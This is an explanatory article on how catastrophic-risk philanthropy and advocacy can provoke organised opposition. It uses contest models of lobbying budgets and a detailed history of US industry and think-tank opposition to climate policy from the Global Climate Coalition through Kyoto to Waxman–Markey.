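# Backlash against catastrophic-risk philanthropy and advocacy

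## How advocacy can provoke opposition and what that costs

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce risks of mass death or civilisational harm, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Some of the money pays for laboratory work and academic research that few people object to. Some is meant to change government policy, and pays for policy institutes, staff who brief legislators, lobbyists and, in the United States, election campaigns. Rules that lower a catastrophic risk usually harm someone's interests, and the people who stand to lose can also hire lobbyists. For example, a carbon price reduces the value of a coal mine, and mandatory safety tests can slow the release of an AI model.

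Counter-mobilization is organised spending, lobbying or campaigning that begins or grows in response to another side's advocacy or to the policy it seeks. Backlash is a broader term for any adverse reaction to advocacy, including an unorganised turn in public or elite opinion. The quantity that matters to a donor is the net return, which is advocacy's gains for its cause minus the losses from the opposition it provoked. This is hard to measure, mostly because it is hard to tell how much of the opposition was provoked by the advocacy. An oil company that lobbies against a carbon tax might have lobbied just as hard if no foundation had ever funded advocacy for one.

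### The donors and the political money

Much of the recent dispute over this kind of giving concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, its members look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. That search has led many of them to pandemics and AI. The introduction's argument for pandemic work is that the US spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the last decade, though pandemics kill far more people than terrorism does.

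The largest EA-aligned funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so a grant from Open Philanthropy was usually the couple's money. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says its staff worked for most of their history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion and had funded AI safety since 2015. It has recently sought other donors too, and directed over $100 million of their money in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

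Donors who want to spend without limit on US elections can give to a super PAC. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign-finance law, explains in *Registering as a Super PAC* that these committees may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. They may not give to federal candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections. They must report their donors, but the reported donor need not be the original source of the money, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

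Most undisclosed money now enters through that gap. Undisclosed money, which journalists usually call "dark money", is political spending whose original donors stay hidden from the public, often because the money passes through a nonprofit. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, counted $1.9 billion of it in the 2024 federal elections, up from the previous record of $1 billion in 2020. About $1.3 billion went from nonprofits and shell companies into super PACs. Nonprofits reported only about $43 million in direct spending to the FEC. Massoglia could not track some categories, such as payments to social-media influencers, so the total is a minimum. The same caution applies to any figure for what one side of a policy fight spent.

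### When opponents organise

Sociologists had a theory of organised opposition decades before the arguments over AI. They call a lasting network of groups formed to resist a particular movement a countermovement. Vidomus (2011), in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of the field, traces interest in the subject to the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to the reform movements of the preceding years intensified. Researchers applied their existing tools for explaining movements to the movements' opponents, examining who controls money and staff, what openings the political system offers, and how activists frame a cause.

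In their influential *Movement and Countermovement Interaction* (1987), Mayer Zald and Bert Useem argued that a visible movement creates grievances by attacking established interests and imposing burdens on other people. It also gives organisers on the other side a target and a set of issues. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), expected a countermovement to arise when the original movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and when political allies are available to help the opposition. They also expected countermovements to do well where different branches and levels of government share authority, because a side that loses in one place can try again in another. In the United States, an extreme case, an industry that loses in a state legislature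 can ask Washington for preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

If opposition grows when advocacy shows signs of success, advocacy that is close to winning should provoke much more of it than advocacy that is making no progress. Heavy opposition is therefore partly a sign that the advocacy works, which makes backlash harder to measure. A donor who saw only the opponents' budget could easily mistake it for a sign that the advocacy was failing.

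Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, apply the theory to the groups that contest climate science and climate policy. They write that elites often organise when a movement threatens to succeed. They date the climate countermovement to 1992, when the Earth Summit in Rio put global environmental problems on governments' agendas. They also attribute the date to conservative activists looking for a new agenda after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. We can't tell from the date alone how much the growing threat to fossil-fuel producers and the supply of experienced activists each contributed.

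### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

When opposition follows advocacy, there are three broad explanations for it:

- The advocacy provoked it. Opponents react to the campaign itself, whether to its size, its donors, its tactics or the candidates it backs, and a quieter campaign for the same policy would have met less resistance.
- The policy threat provoked it. A policy threat is the loss that a proposed rule would impose on a firm or group, whoever pays for the advocacy behind it. A firm facing this loss fights the bill in the same way whether its backers are foundation grantees or a senator acting alone.
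- Opponents were organising anyway. Their money, staff and plans were in place before the advocates arrived, and the advocates at most gave them a name to put in the advertisements.

The cause of the opposition matters to a donor because the remedies differ. If the advocacy provoked it, the donor can reduce it somewhat by spending less or choosing other tactics and messengers. If the policy threat provoked it, tact won't help much, and the donor has to seek a weaker rule, find a way to make the rule cheaper for the people it burdens, or accept the opposition. If opponents were organising anyway, their opposition shouldn't be subtracted from the advocates' gains. In practice the explanations overlap. A grant that makes a bill more likely to pass also makes firms more likely to lose from it, and they may respond without knowing or caring who funded the advocacy. That opposition should be subtracted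 from the grant's gains, since it would not have appeared without the grant, but it isn't a reason for the donor to be more discreet.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. Opponents who registered a committee or hired lobbyists before the advocates spent anything were probably not reacting to the spending. Opposition that rises and falls with the legislative calendar suggests that opponents are reacting to a policy threat. Jacques and Dunlap, reviewing earlier studies, report that climate-denial publications came in response to outside events such as pending legislation. Timing can be hard to interpret, however, because firms can prepare for a campaign they see coming, and bills and the campaigns for them tend to arrive together. Disclosure rules also delay some of the evidence. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes donors who pass money through another committee shortly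 before an election, so that the filings naming them appear after the vote.

Opponents' stated motives are more direct evidence but less reliable. A company has more reason to say publicly that it is resisting a billionaire's secretive network than that it is avoiding a compliance cost. Its motives may not be apparent from its advertisements either. Petry notes that the AI and cryptocurrency industries, among the biggest spenders, routinely run political advertising unrelated to their business. Private documents deserve more weight, as do statements that embarrass the person who made them.

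It also helps to know whether opposition grows with the advocates' spending while the proposed policy stays the same. If the advocacy itself provokes opponents, doubling its budget should increase opposition even to an unchanged bill. If opponents care only about the policy, their effort should depend on how much they stand to lose and how likely the bill is to pass. These effects are hard to separate because advocates also raise money by pointing at their opponents, both sides spend more when a vote looks close, and lobbyists often visit a legislator because the other side has just been there (political scientists call this counteractive lobbying).

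The closest thing to an experiment is to compare a bill with a similar one that had no philanthropic money behind it, or a campaign with a similar one that threatened nobody's revenue. If an industry fought just as hard against the bill without philanthropic money, foundations added little to the opposition to the other bill. Good pairs are rare, since bills that look alike on paper differ in sponsors, states and years. Even a rough pair is better evidence than a confident claim in a press release, and together with evidence on timing, it can often rule out at least one of the explanations.

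### A contest between two budgets

None of this yet gives the size of the cost. For that, economists use a contest model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of total spending. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, traces the approach to Gordon Tullock's work of 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger's of 1974 on firms that compete for government favours. Let advocates spend x on getting a law passed and opponents spend y on stopping it. In the simplest version the law passes with probability

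p = x / (x + y)

Corchón points out that p can also stand for a share of the prize, which suits lobbying well. A p of 20% then means policy moves a fifth of the way from what opponents want to what advocates want.

Suppose the law would cost opponents V, their stake. They choose y to keep the sum of their expected loss, pV, and their own spending, y, as low as possible. One more dollar of opposition lowers p by x/(x + y)² and so saves them Vx/(x + y)² in expected losses. They go on adding dollars until the last one saves exactly a dollar, which happens when (x + y)² = Vx. Their best reply is therefore

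y = √(Vx) − x

as long as the advocates spend less than V. Putting that back into the first formula gives p = √(x/V).

Suppose $400 million is at stake in a proposed law. If advocates spend $4 million, the opponents' best response is to spend $36 million, and the law has a 10% chance of passing. If advocates instead spend $16 million, opponents raise their spending to $64 million and the chance rises to 20%. Had opponents stayed at $36 million, the chance would have risen to 31%, so their extra spending removed about half of the advocates' gain.

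Roughly the same result holds for small budgets in general. After opponents reply, the return on one more dollar is 1/(2√(Vx)), which is 1/(2(1 − p)) times what the dollar would have achieved against a fixed opponent. This ratio is about one half when p is near zero, reaches one when the two sides are level, and exceeds one beyond that point because opponents who are losing cut their spending. Morgan and Várdy (2005) show in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* that, in a broader family of contests, a side's best reply rises while it is ahead, peaks when the two are even and falls once it is behind. In the example, opponents spend at most $100 million, which they do when the advocates also spend $100 million. An extra dollar of advocacy never lowers the chance of the law, so this kind of reply makes advocacy less productive but cannot make it counterproductive.

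The return on a dollar also bears on how effective altruists choose causes. Coefficient Giving measures neglectedness by the philanthropic money a cause already attracts, on the reasoning that a dollar goes further where less has been given. In the formula, the return falls in the same way whether the advocates' existing budget (x) or the opponents' stake (V) rises. A fourfold increase in either halves the value of the next dollar. An extra dollar can therefore achieve little even in a field with almost no money if a rich industry has a lot to lose there.

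Advocates who can foresee their opponents' response can do better by spending less if they are the weaker side, and by spending more if they are the stronger. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) finds that when one side commits to its effort first, a favourite commits more than it would if both sides chose at once, and an underdog commits less. Suppose a law is worth $100 million to its advocates and would cost their opponents $400 million. If both sides choose at once, advocates spend $16 million and opponents spend $64 million, and neither would gain by changing its budget alone. If the advocates go first, their best budget is $6.25 million, and opponents respond with $43.75 million. The law's chance of passing drops from 20% to 12.5%, but its expected value to the advocates, minus their spending, rises from $4 million to $6.25 million. Advocates who valued the law at $600 million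 would instead gain by raising their budget from $144 million to $225 million, because opponents would then cut theirs from $96 million to $75 million.

This case for restraint depends on opponents seeing the restraint. Morgan and Várdy show that if opponents must pay even a small amount to find out what the advocates spent, the benefit of going first disappears. Opponents can work out what the advocates will want to spend, so they don't pay to check. The advocates then gain nothing by holding back, and the budgets return to $16 million and $64 million. Morgan and Várdy think many legislative fights are like this. It may be easy to learn that a pressure group hired a Washington lobbying firm, but nobody can tell how effective the firm was until Congress votes. The result rests on strong assumptions, since both sides must know each other's stakes and reason without error. Still, it shows how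 hidden spending can provoke a response, because opponents can respond to what they expect as well as to what they see.

Some evidence suggests that people behave in roughly this way. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) ran an experimental contest in which favourites who moved first committed more than they would have in a simultaneous game, and underdogs often chose the best reply. The behaviour only partly matched the theory, and the two sides together spent significantly more of the prize's value than in the simultaneous equilibrium. The favourite moved first in this experiment, whereas in the cases that matter most here, a small group of advocates usually moves first and a richer industry decides how to respond.

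### How more spending can lower the chance of winning

The simple formula has an odd implication: if opponents spend nothing, a single dollar of advocacy passes the law with certainty. Real bills die without anyone spending money against them. Committees run out of time, governors use their vetoes, and most legislators prefer to leave things as they are. One way to represent this is to give the status quo a weight of its own, here 60:

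p = x / (x + y + 60)

With amounts in millions of dollars, this is equivalent to somebody always spending $60 million against the law at no cost to the opponents. Opposition also has a start-up cost, which the calculation has so far left out. Competing companies have to agree on who pays, hire staff and set up an organisation before they run the first advertisement. This example sets that cost at $6 million and keeps the opponents' stake at $400 million.

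Small campaigns now meet no organised opposition, because the status quo already makes the law unlikely to pass. As the advocates' budget grows, so does the loss that opponents can expect from doing nothing. The entry threshold is the level of advocacy at which it becomes worthwhile for opponents to pay the cost of organising, and in this example it is $36 million. At that budget, if opponents stay out, the law has a 37.5% chance (36 divided by 96) and their expected loss is $150 million. If they organise, their best budget is $24 million, which lowers the chance to 30% and the expected loss to $120 million. Adding the $24 million and the $6 million start-up cost brings the total back to $150 million. If the advocates spend slightly more than $36 million, organising is cheaper for opponents than staying out.

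| Advocates spend | Opponents spend | Chance of the law |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | nothing | 14% |
| $20m | nothing | 25% |
| just under $36m | nothing | 37.5% |
| just over $36m | $24m | 30% |
| $56.25m | $33.75m | 37.5% |
| $80m | $39m | 45% |

Here the return does turn negative. The dollar that takes the advocates over the threshold, at about $36 million, loses them 7.5 percentage points, and they have to spend about $20 million more to get back to where they were. A donor who knew where the threshold was would either stop short of it or go well past it, because a budget between about $36 million and $56 million achieves less than one just below the threshold.

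Past the threshold, some of the advocates' spending has made things worse, because $36 million against organised opponents buys the same 30% chance that about $26 million would have bought against none. The campaign as a whole has still helped, since the chance with no money would have been zero. It is much easier to show that a donor's last grant backfired than that the donor should never have funded the campaign.

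The threshold depends heavily on the size of the policy threat. If the opponents' stake doubles to $800 million, they organise once advocates spend about $10 million. If it falls to $300 million, they never organise, whatever the advocates spend, because a fight would save them less than the $6 million it costs to begin one. So the advocacy and the policy threat can both cause the same opposition, since the threat determines whether a threshold exists and the spending determines whether advocates cross it. Investigators can also check whether the opposition crossed a threshold or grew gradually. Opponents who are already organised should raise their budgets gradually, while a crossed threshold should lead to new organisations within a short time.

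The stake, the status-quo weight and the start-up cost are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so all the dollar figures here, including the $36 million, are illustrative and not estimates for a real bill. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode fitted a contest model to data on lobbying over a US climate bill, but fitting the threshold version would require knowing what opponents would have done in fights that never took place.

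### What the model leaves out

The model covers one fight, but opposition can outlast the fight that started it. Jacques and Dunlap describe a climate countermovement that has been active for more than three decades. In the example above, groups that already exist do not have to pay the $6 million again, so in the next fight over a similar law they begin to respond when advocates spend about $13.5 million, rather than $36 million. A later $30 million campaign would have a 27% chance of success against these groups, compared with 33% if there were no organised opponents. On this account, a donor who crosses the threshold once makes later campaigns harder, including campaigns that other donors pay for.

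Organised opponents can also move to other issues and places. Jacques and Dunlap report that climate denial began in the United States and spread gradually to other countries, typically through conservative think tanks. A group set up to stop one state's AI bill could likewise go on to seek federal preemption of every state's AI laws. In the formula, the worst outcome for advocates is failing to get their law. But preemption could take away laws they had already won, which would leave them worse off than if they had spent nothing.

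Opposition can also damage the advocates' credibility, which the formula leaves out because it counts only dollars. Opponents can attack advocates' honesty as well as their proposals, as they have in the climate case. According to Jacques and Dunlap, attacks on scientists' integrity became especially prominent in 2009 and 2010, with the "Climategate" controversy over climate researchers' emails. If such attacks made each dollar of advocacy count for half as much, the $16 million campaign in the simple contest would have a 14% chance of success, down from 20%. The attacks could also harm researchers who never took part in the campaign, and that harm would not appear in any budget.

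The remaining omitted factor helps the advocates. Opposition draws attention to an issue, and some of those who notice will side with the advocates, including rival companies, voters who dislike the opponents' money, and donors who had thought the issue too obscure to support. In the threshold example, about $20 million of new support from such allies would fully offset the opponents' arrival. Whether these allies appear depends on who the opponents are and how clumsily they act, and a donor has little control over either.

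## The US groups that oppose climate policy, 1989–2018

Climate policy has had organised opponents in the United States since June 1989, when the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a business lobby, set up the Global Climate Coalition with sixteen member organisations. Conservative think tanks began opposing climate policy in the 1990s, and they and the business groups campaigned together against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions limits for developed countries. Researchers have since obtained tax filings and some internal memos from these groups and built a dataset of similar groups worldwide. These records make the US network a good case for testing whether advocacy provoked the opposition to it.

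### The Global Climate Coalition

*Advocating inaction*, a history of the coalition by the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022), suggests that two events prompted the companies to organise. In the summer of 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming was causing that year's abnormal heat, and industry considered his presentation "very alarmist". The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had also imposed mandatory cuts on the petrochemical industry, and companies wanted to avoid the same treatment for carbon. Legislators were already proposing to cut emissions by 20% by 2000. Environmental groups were also pressing for action, but both triggers Brulle identifies originated within government.

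The coalition grew to 79 members by June 1991. On average, electric utilities made up about 22% of members, and coal, steel and rail interests another 22%. Oil and gas organisations made up only 15%, although the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies from the start. Members paid for everything through dues, which in 1994 ran from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. Its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 totalled $8.3 million and peaked at just over $2 million in 1997. NAM had covered the coalition's costs in earlier years, for which there are no financial records.

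The coalition used that money to lobby Congress and the White House, send delegations to the UN climate talks, pay for economic studies and run press campaigns. Within a month of its founding, it released its first study, estimating that the proposed 20% cut would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. One of the economists behind the coalition's studies later said they had deliberately neglected the costs of failing to act.

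The coalition also argued that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts. In December 1995 its own scientists told it, in a draft internal memo, that virtually all the contrarian arguments were false. Its leaders kept using these arguments. They also joined an attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific advisory body, reported a human influence on the climate. The memo is better evidence of motive than any advertisement, and suggests that the members were resisting regulation, whatever they believed about the science.

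The coalition stepped up its efforts as the threat of binding limits grew. In 1992 governments at the Rio Earth Summit agreed to a climate treaty without binding cuts, and the coalition urged the Senate to approve it. In 1993 it successfully lobbied for a voluntary national climate plan. In April 1995 governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate numerical limits with deadlines. The coalition viewed this as a disaster and intensified its efforts, then did so again after the Clinton administration came out for mandatory cuts in 1996. By 1997 its staff were meeting members of Congress every week. They helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts or would seriously harm the US economy.

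The Senate passed the resolution 95–0 in July 1997. Brulle claims only that the coalition contributed to the unanimous vote, which one lobby could hardly have secured alone. In September the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million publicity campaign against the coming treaty. That was more than the coalition itself recorded spending from 1994 to 2001.

Negotiators agreed the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway. The coalition tried to raise money for another campaign, this time against ratification, and mostly failed. Member companies thought the Byrd–Hagel resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate already made ratification impossible, and one coalition official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there for it". Companies stopped paying once they no longer saw the treaty as a danger, even though the US government still supported it. This is easier to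 explain if they were responding to a policy threat than if environmental campaigning had provoked them.

President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in March 2001, and the coalition announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded. Officials' talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". This may have been flattery, and the coalition was far from the only group giving input. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, describes a lobbying effort by coal producers, coal users and conservative groups in the administration's first weeks. Coal interests had given more than $250,000 to Bush's campaign, and gave the Republican National Committee $4.7 million between 1997 and 2002. None of this appears in the coalition's budget, so $8.3 million greatly understates what industry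 spent on the issue.

### The think tanks and the fight over Kyoto

Aaron McCright and Dunlap (2003) argue in *Defeating Kyoto* that conservatives saw a binding climate treaty as a threat to economic growth, free markets and national sovereignty. That would explain why the think tanks opposed one even though they sold no coal or oil. Conservatives had disliked earlier pollution rules too, but a limit on carbon dioxide would affect nearly the whole economy.

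Most of these think tanks also already had staff, donors and contacts in Congress from earlier work on taxes, welfare and defence. In terms of the threshold model, they had already done most of the work needed to start. Brulle dates the countermovement to 1989, when industry organised, while Jacques and Dunlap date it to 1992. The conservatives' search for a new agenda after the Soviet collapse can't explain why manufacturers organised, because they did so two years before the collapse.

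An earlier study, *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000), examined 224 documents on global warming from the websites of fourteen conservative think tanks. The documents made three main claims: that the evidence for warming was weak or wrong, that warming would be beneficial if it happened, and that policies to stop it would do more harm than good. None of the documents dated from 1990, and 166 dated from 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. The increase looks like a response to the treaty, though the method exaggerates it. McCright and Dunlap finished their search in April 1998, and think tanks were presumably less likely to have posted documents written before they had websites.

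Their 2003 article describes how the think tanks promoted this material through press conferences for members of Congress, radio advertisements, and books and policy papers published without scientific peer review. The think tanks also relied on five scientists who publicly doubted mainstream climate research, four of whom held fellowships or similar posts at one or more of them. Trade associations could lobby and pay for advertising but had an obvious commercial interest, whereas the think tanks could supply experts who appeared independent.

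These experts got much more attention in Congress after Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections. McCright and Dunlap classified 287 testimonies at 37 hearings on global warming between 1990 and 1997. Industry representatives, think-tank fellows and the five sceptics together gave fewer than 10% of the testimonies in 1993 and 54% in 1997. Natural scientists without ties to either side gave one of the 26 testimonies in 1997. The new majority chose the witnesses, so part of this increase reflects an election that had little to do with climate advocacy. The approaching Kyoto conference probably explains some of the rest, but the two causes overlap too much in time to separate their effects.

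Organised groups mobilised against the Kyoto Protocol and defeated it, with little sign of a wider backlash among voters. McCright and Dunlap cite a 1998 poll in which a strong majority of Americans favoured ratifying the protocol.

### Who paid, and how much of it went to climate

Brulle made the first comprehensive attempt to trace the network's money in a study published in 2014. He combined tax filings with a database of foundation grants, according to *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, a summary from Drexel University, his employer at the time. The final sample covered 91 organisations and 140 foundations from 2003 to 2010. The organisations' combined income was just over $900 million a year, including an average of $64 million in identifiable foundation support. Most of that support came from conservative foundations such as the Searle Freedom Trust and the Sarah Scaife Foundation.

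The $900 million is the combined income of all the organisations in the sample, not their spending on climate. Most of them work on many issues, and a think tank that spends a twentieth of its budget on climate is still counted in full. The sample also includes trade associations, which collect dues for many kinds of services to their members. Brulle noted that not all of the income went to climate activities, but he could not determine how much did.

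Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, extended the period to 2018 and estimated the share of the groups' spending that went to climate. They started with 508 candidate organisations and kept 128, leaving out trade associations. They then downloaded over 615,000 documents from the groups' websites and identified those mainly about climate or energy using a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. If a tenth of a group's documents in a given year were mainly about climate or energy, they counted a tenth of its spending that year as climate spending.

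| | Brulle's 2014 study | Brulle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2003–2010 | 2003–2018 |
| Organisations | 91 | 128 |
| Trade associations | included | excluded |
| Money for all purposes, per year | just over $900m (income) | $616m (contributions) |
| Identifiable foundation grants, per year | $64m | about $166m |
| Estimated climate and energy spending, per year | no estimate | $36m |

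The $36 million estimate is about 6% of the average yearly contributions. Brulle and colleagues put the climate share at about 8% of total funding, which doesn't quite match their dollar figures. If the later estimate is roughly right and the two samples are similar enough to compare, treating the $900 million as the climate opposition's budget would overstate it by a factor of about 25.

The estimate could be well off in either direction. It uses web pages as a measure of spending, although a press release costs much less than a book or a conference. It also leaves out trade associations and companies, so it misses most of the corporate lobbying that mattered in the fight over the 2009 climate bill. It is best read as a rough figure for what nonprofit groups spent on persuasion.

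The identifiable foundation grants are much larger in the newer study partly because the researchers searched more sources, including foundations' own tax returns and published lists of grantees. Even so, they could not identify the source of 74% of all contributions to these groups. The unidentified share ranged from 25% to 100% for individual organisations. Some of this money could be small donations from ordinary supporters, since researchers cannot distinguish these from a few very large gifts in US tax disclosures. The 74% is therefore a measure of how little outsiders know about the groups' donors and cannot be used to estimate how much came from fossil-fuel companies.

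The original source of some traceable grants is also hidden. Donors Trust and its sister organisation, Donors Capital Fund, pass on money from donors they do not name, and together made 13.7% of the grants in the newer study. According to Drexel University, Donors Trust grew rapidly around the time that ExxonMobil's foundation and foundations linked to the Koch family, which owns an oil and chemicals conglomerate, stopped making publicly traceable contributions in 2008. The timing is the only evidence that these foundations rerouted their money through Donors Trust, and the Koch foundations still rank among the largest grant makers over the full period to 2018.

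Total contributions to the 128 organisations rose fairly steadily, from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, though most of that growth presumably had nothing to do with climate. Estimated climate spending peaked at $57 million in 2012, two years after the cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate, and then declined, but stayed well above its level before 2008. The Global Climate Coalition had lost its funding soon after Kyoto appeared to have failed. The think tanks, by contrast, did not depend on annual dues from members who paid only when they saw a threat. Brulle and colleagues attribute the think tanks' stability to conservative foundations, which support the same institutions for decades, whereas progressive foundations tend to fund individual projects.

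### A test across countries

In the United States, environmental groups, climate bills and their opponents all grew over the same period. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, looked for a pattern across many countries. They compiled a list of 548 organisations in 51 countries that had worked against climate action. Their sources were earlier academic lists, a database of climate disinformation, and records of the climate-sceptic conferences that the Heartland Institute, a US think tank, has run since 2008. The list includes think tanks, trade associations and foundations but no companies or government agencies. The United States has the most organisations, with 350, followed by Britain with 34.

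Furuta and Bromley recorded for each year from 1990 to 2018 whether a country had ever had such an organisation. They then used panel logistic regressions, each covering 162 to 164 countries, to estimate how the odds of having had one change with a country's characteristics. Their controls included income, democracy, industrial activity, greenhouse-gas emissions per person, oil rents (roughly, the surplus a country earns from oil production, as a share of its economy) and an index of how readily a country forms associations of any kind.

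They measured environmental commitment in four ways:

- the number of international environmental agreements in force in the country
- the age of its environment ministry
- the number of domestic environmental organisations
- the cumulative number of climate laws and policies

Each of the four measures predicted the presence of an opposing group. In the model with climate laws, for example, each additional law or policy was associated with about 57% higher odds of a country having such a group. Furuta and Bromley also combined the measures into an index. With other variables held at their averages, countries with the strongest environmental commitment had a predicted probability of about 50% of having an opposing group, compared with less than 20% for those with the weakest.

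Countries with higher oil rents were significantly less likely to have an opposing group in most of the models, though the association was not significant in the model with environmental organisations. Industrial activity and emissions per person made no significant difference. The main results held when Furuta and Bromley dropped the United States, and they found no significant effect of right-wing or populist leaders. They conclude that the groups are largely a cultural reaction, in which environmental policy makes the issue more visible and gives otherwise dissimilar opponents a shared identity.

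The oil result is weaker evidence against economic self-interest than it looks. Oil rents measure how much a country might lose from climate policy, but producers have little reason to organise against a policy their government doesn't intend to adopt. In many oil-dependent countries the state owns the industry, which therefore has little need for think tanks to gain access to ministers. Oil rents also exclude coal and electric utilities, which supplied far more of the Global Climate Coalition's members than oil and gas did. And when Furuta and Bromley analysed the number of organisations in each country instead of whether it had any, countries with higher emissions per person had more organisations in some of their models.

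A more serious problem is that Furuta and Bromley couldn't find out when most organisations began to work on climate, so they used the year of founding instead and assigned every group founded before 1990 to 1990. The American Petroleum Institute dates from 1919 and the Heritage Foundation from 1973, and neither began as a reaction to climate policy. A free-market institute founded in 1995 to campaign against taxes would count as new climate opposition from 1995, even if it first mentioned the climate in 2005.

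This coding gives 25 countries an opposing group from the first year of the data. A country coded "yes" stays "yes" in every later year, so the data cannot show opposition emerging after environmental policy in these 25. That leaves at most 26 countries where they could, and fewer by 2018, when the models end.

Most of the evidence must therefore come from comparing different countries with each other. Furuta and Bromley used random-effects models, which combine these comparisons with changes inside each country over time. A fixed-effects model would have used only the changes inside countries, so it would have discarded every country whose outcome never changed, which is most of them. With random effects, however, any lasting difference between countries that the controls miss, such as a tradition of privately funded think tanks, can look like an effect of environmental policy. These differences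 are probably large. In the model with climate laws, the standard deviation of the unexplained variation between countries is as large as the estimated effect of about thirty laws.

The list may also be biased towards countries with active environmental movements. Scholars and activists compiled many of the underlying sources, and these countries have more people looking for the movement's opponents. Better detection could therefore explain some of the correlation between environmental organisations and opposing groups.

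### Advocacy or policy

The most important limit for a donor is that Furuta and Bromley tested environmental organisations and climate laws in separate models. Countries with many environmental organisations also tend to have more climate laws, so the estimate for one can include the effect of the other. If only laws provoked opposition, countries with many organisations would still have more opposing groups. Similarly, laws could appear to provoke opposition even if only organisations did. Putting both measures in one model would help somewhat, but so few countries changed status that the estimates might be too imprecise to separate the two effects well.

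The study also lacks funding data for either side. It counts a two-person institute in a small country the same as the whole American network, and the number of environmental organisations doesn't show how much donors gave them or whether they spent it on lobbying or on planting trees. The results therefore can't show whether an extra million dollars of advocacy provokes more opposition when policy stays the same. Furuta and Bromley themselves argue that governments play the larger role, because laws reach more people than activists do, impose costs on those people and give them a single target.

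The American history supports the same conclusion, with better evidence on timing. Companies organised after seeing what binding rules could do under an earlier treaty. They accepted a climate treaty without binding rules, spent most when Kyoto approached, and lost interest when the Senate seemed certain to block it. A quieter environmental movement would probably have met much the same industry opposition once binding limits were under consideration. Some of that opposition still counts against the advocates' net return, to the extent that they helped bring those limits under consideration, but nobody has measured how much.

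Advocates may even have weakened the coalition by targeting its members directly. BP left in 1996, and most of the major oil and car companies followed over the next several years, under pressure from shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action. Brulle also quotes a coalition official who said that after Kyoto many firms thought the treaty would never be ratified and "turned their attention elsewhere". Both explanations are plausible for the later departures, but the second doesn't fit BP, which left more than a year before Kyoto, when the threat of a binding treaty was still growing.

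## The failure of the Waxman–Markey climate bill, 2009–2010

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after the two House Democrats who wrote it, would have cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and roughly 80% below it by 2050. Its main provision was a federal limit on carbon emissions. Several large companies supported such a limit in 2009, including BP, which had left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on it or on any alternative, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up trying to pass one in July 2010.

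Waxman–Markey relied on cap and trade. The government would issue a limited number of permits to emit greenhouse gases, reduce the number over time and let companies trade them, so that the companies that could cut emissions most cheaply would make most of the cuts. Congress had used a similar method against acid rain in 1990, with the support of a Republican president and an electric-utility executive. Environmental groups therefore expected cap and trade to divide industry and win some Republican votes. It did divide industry, but according to the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, companies and other groups spent more on lobbying over this bill than over any other US policy between 2000 and 2016.

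### The foundations' plan

In 2006 several of the richest US foundations hired consultants to work out what philanthropy could do about climate change. The resulting report, *Design to Win* (2007), recommended cap and trade in the United States and the European Union, along with a binding international agreement. It estimated that philanthropists were giving about $200 million a year to the most important climate priorities, and called for another $600 million a year. In response, according to the political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013), major foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to a new foundation, ClimateWorks, which opened in 2008.

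Most of this money was not for the US bill. *Climate Shift* (Nisbet 2011) traced 1,248 climate and energy grants, totaling $368 million, that nine foundations aligned with the plan made between 2008 and 2010. Only $39 million was associated with support for cap and trade. That figure is too low, because some records were missing and other grants to the same environmental groups must have helped the campaign indirectly. But the $1.1 billion greatly overstates the campaign's budget, much as the think tanks' combined income overstates their spending on climate.

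Foundation grants also helped environmental groups take part in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition that went public in January 2007. Its members were more than two dozen large companies and a few environmental organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members paid dues of $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating a detailed cap-and-trade proposal, which they published in January 2009. They believed that Republicans listened to business and would vote for a proposal that enough companies supported.

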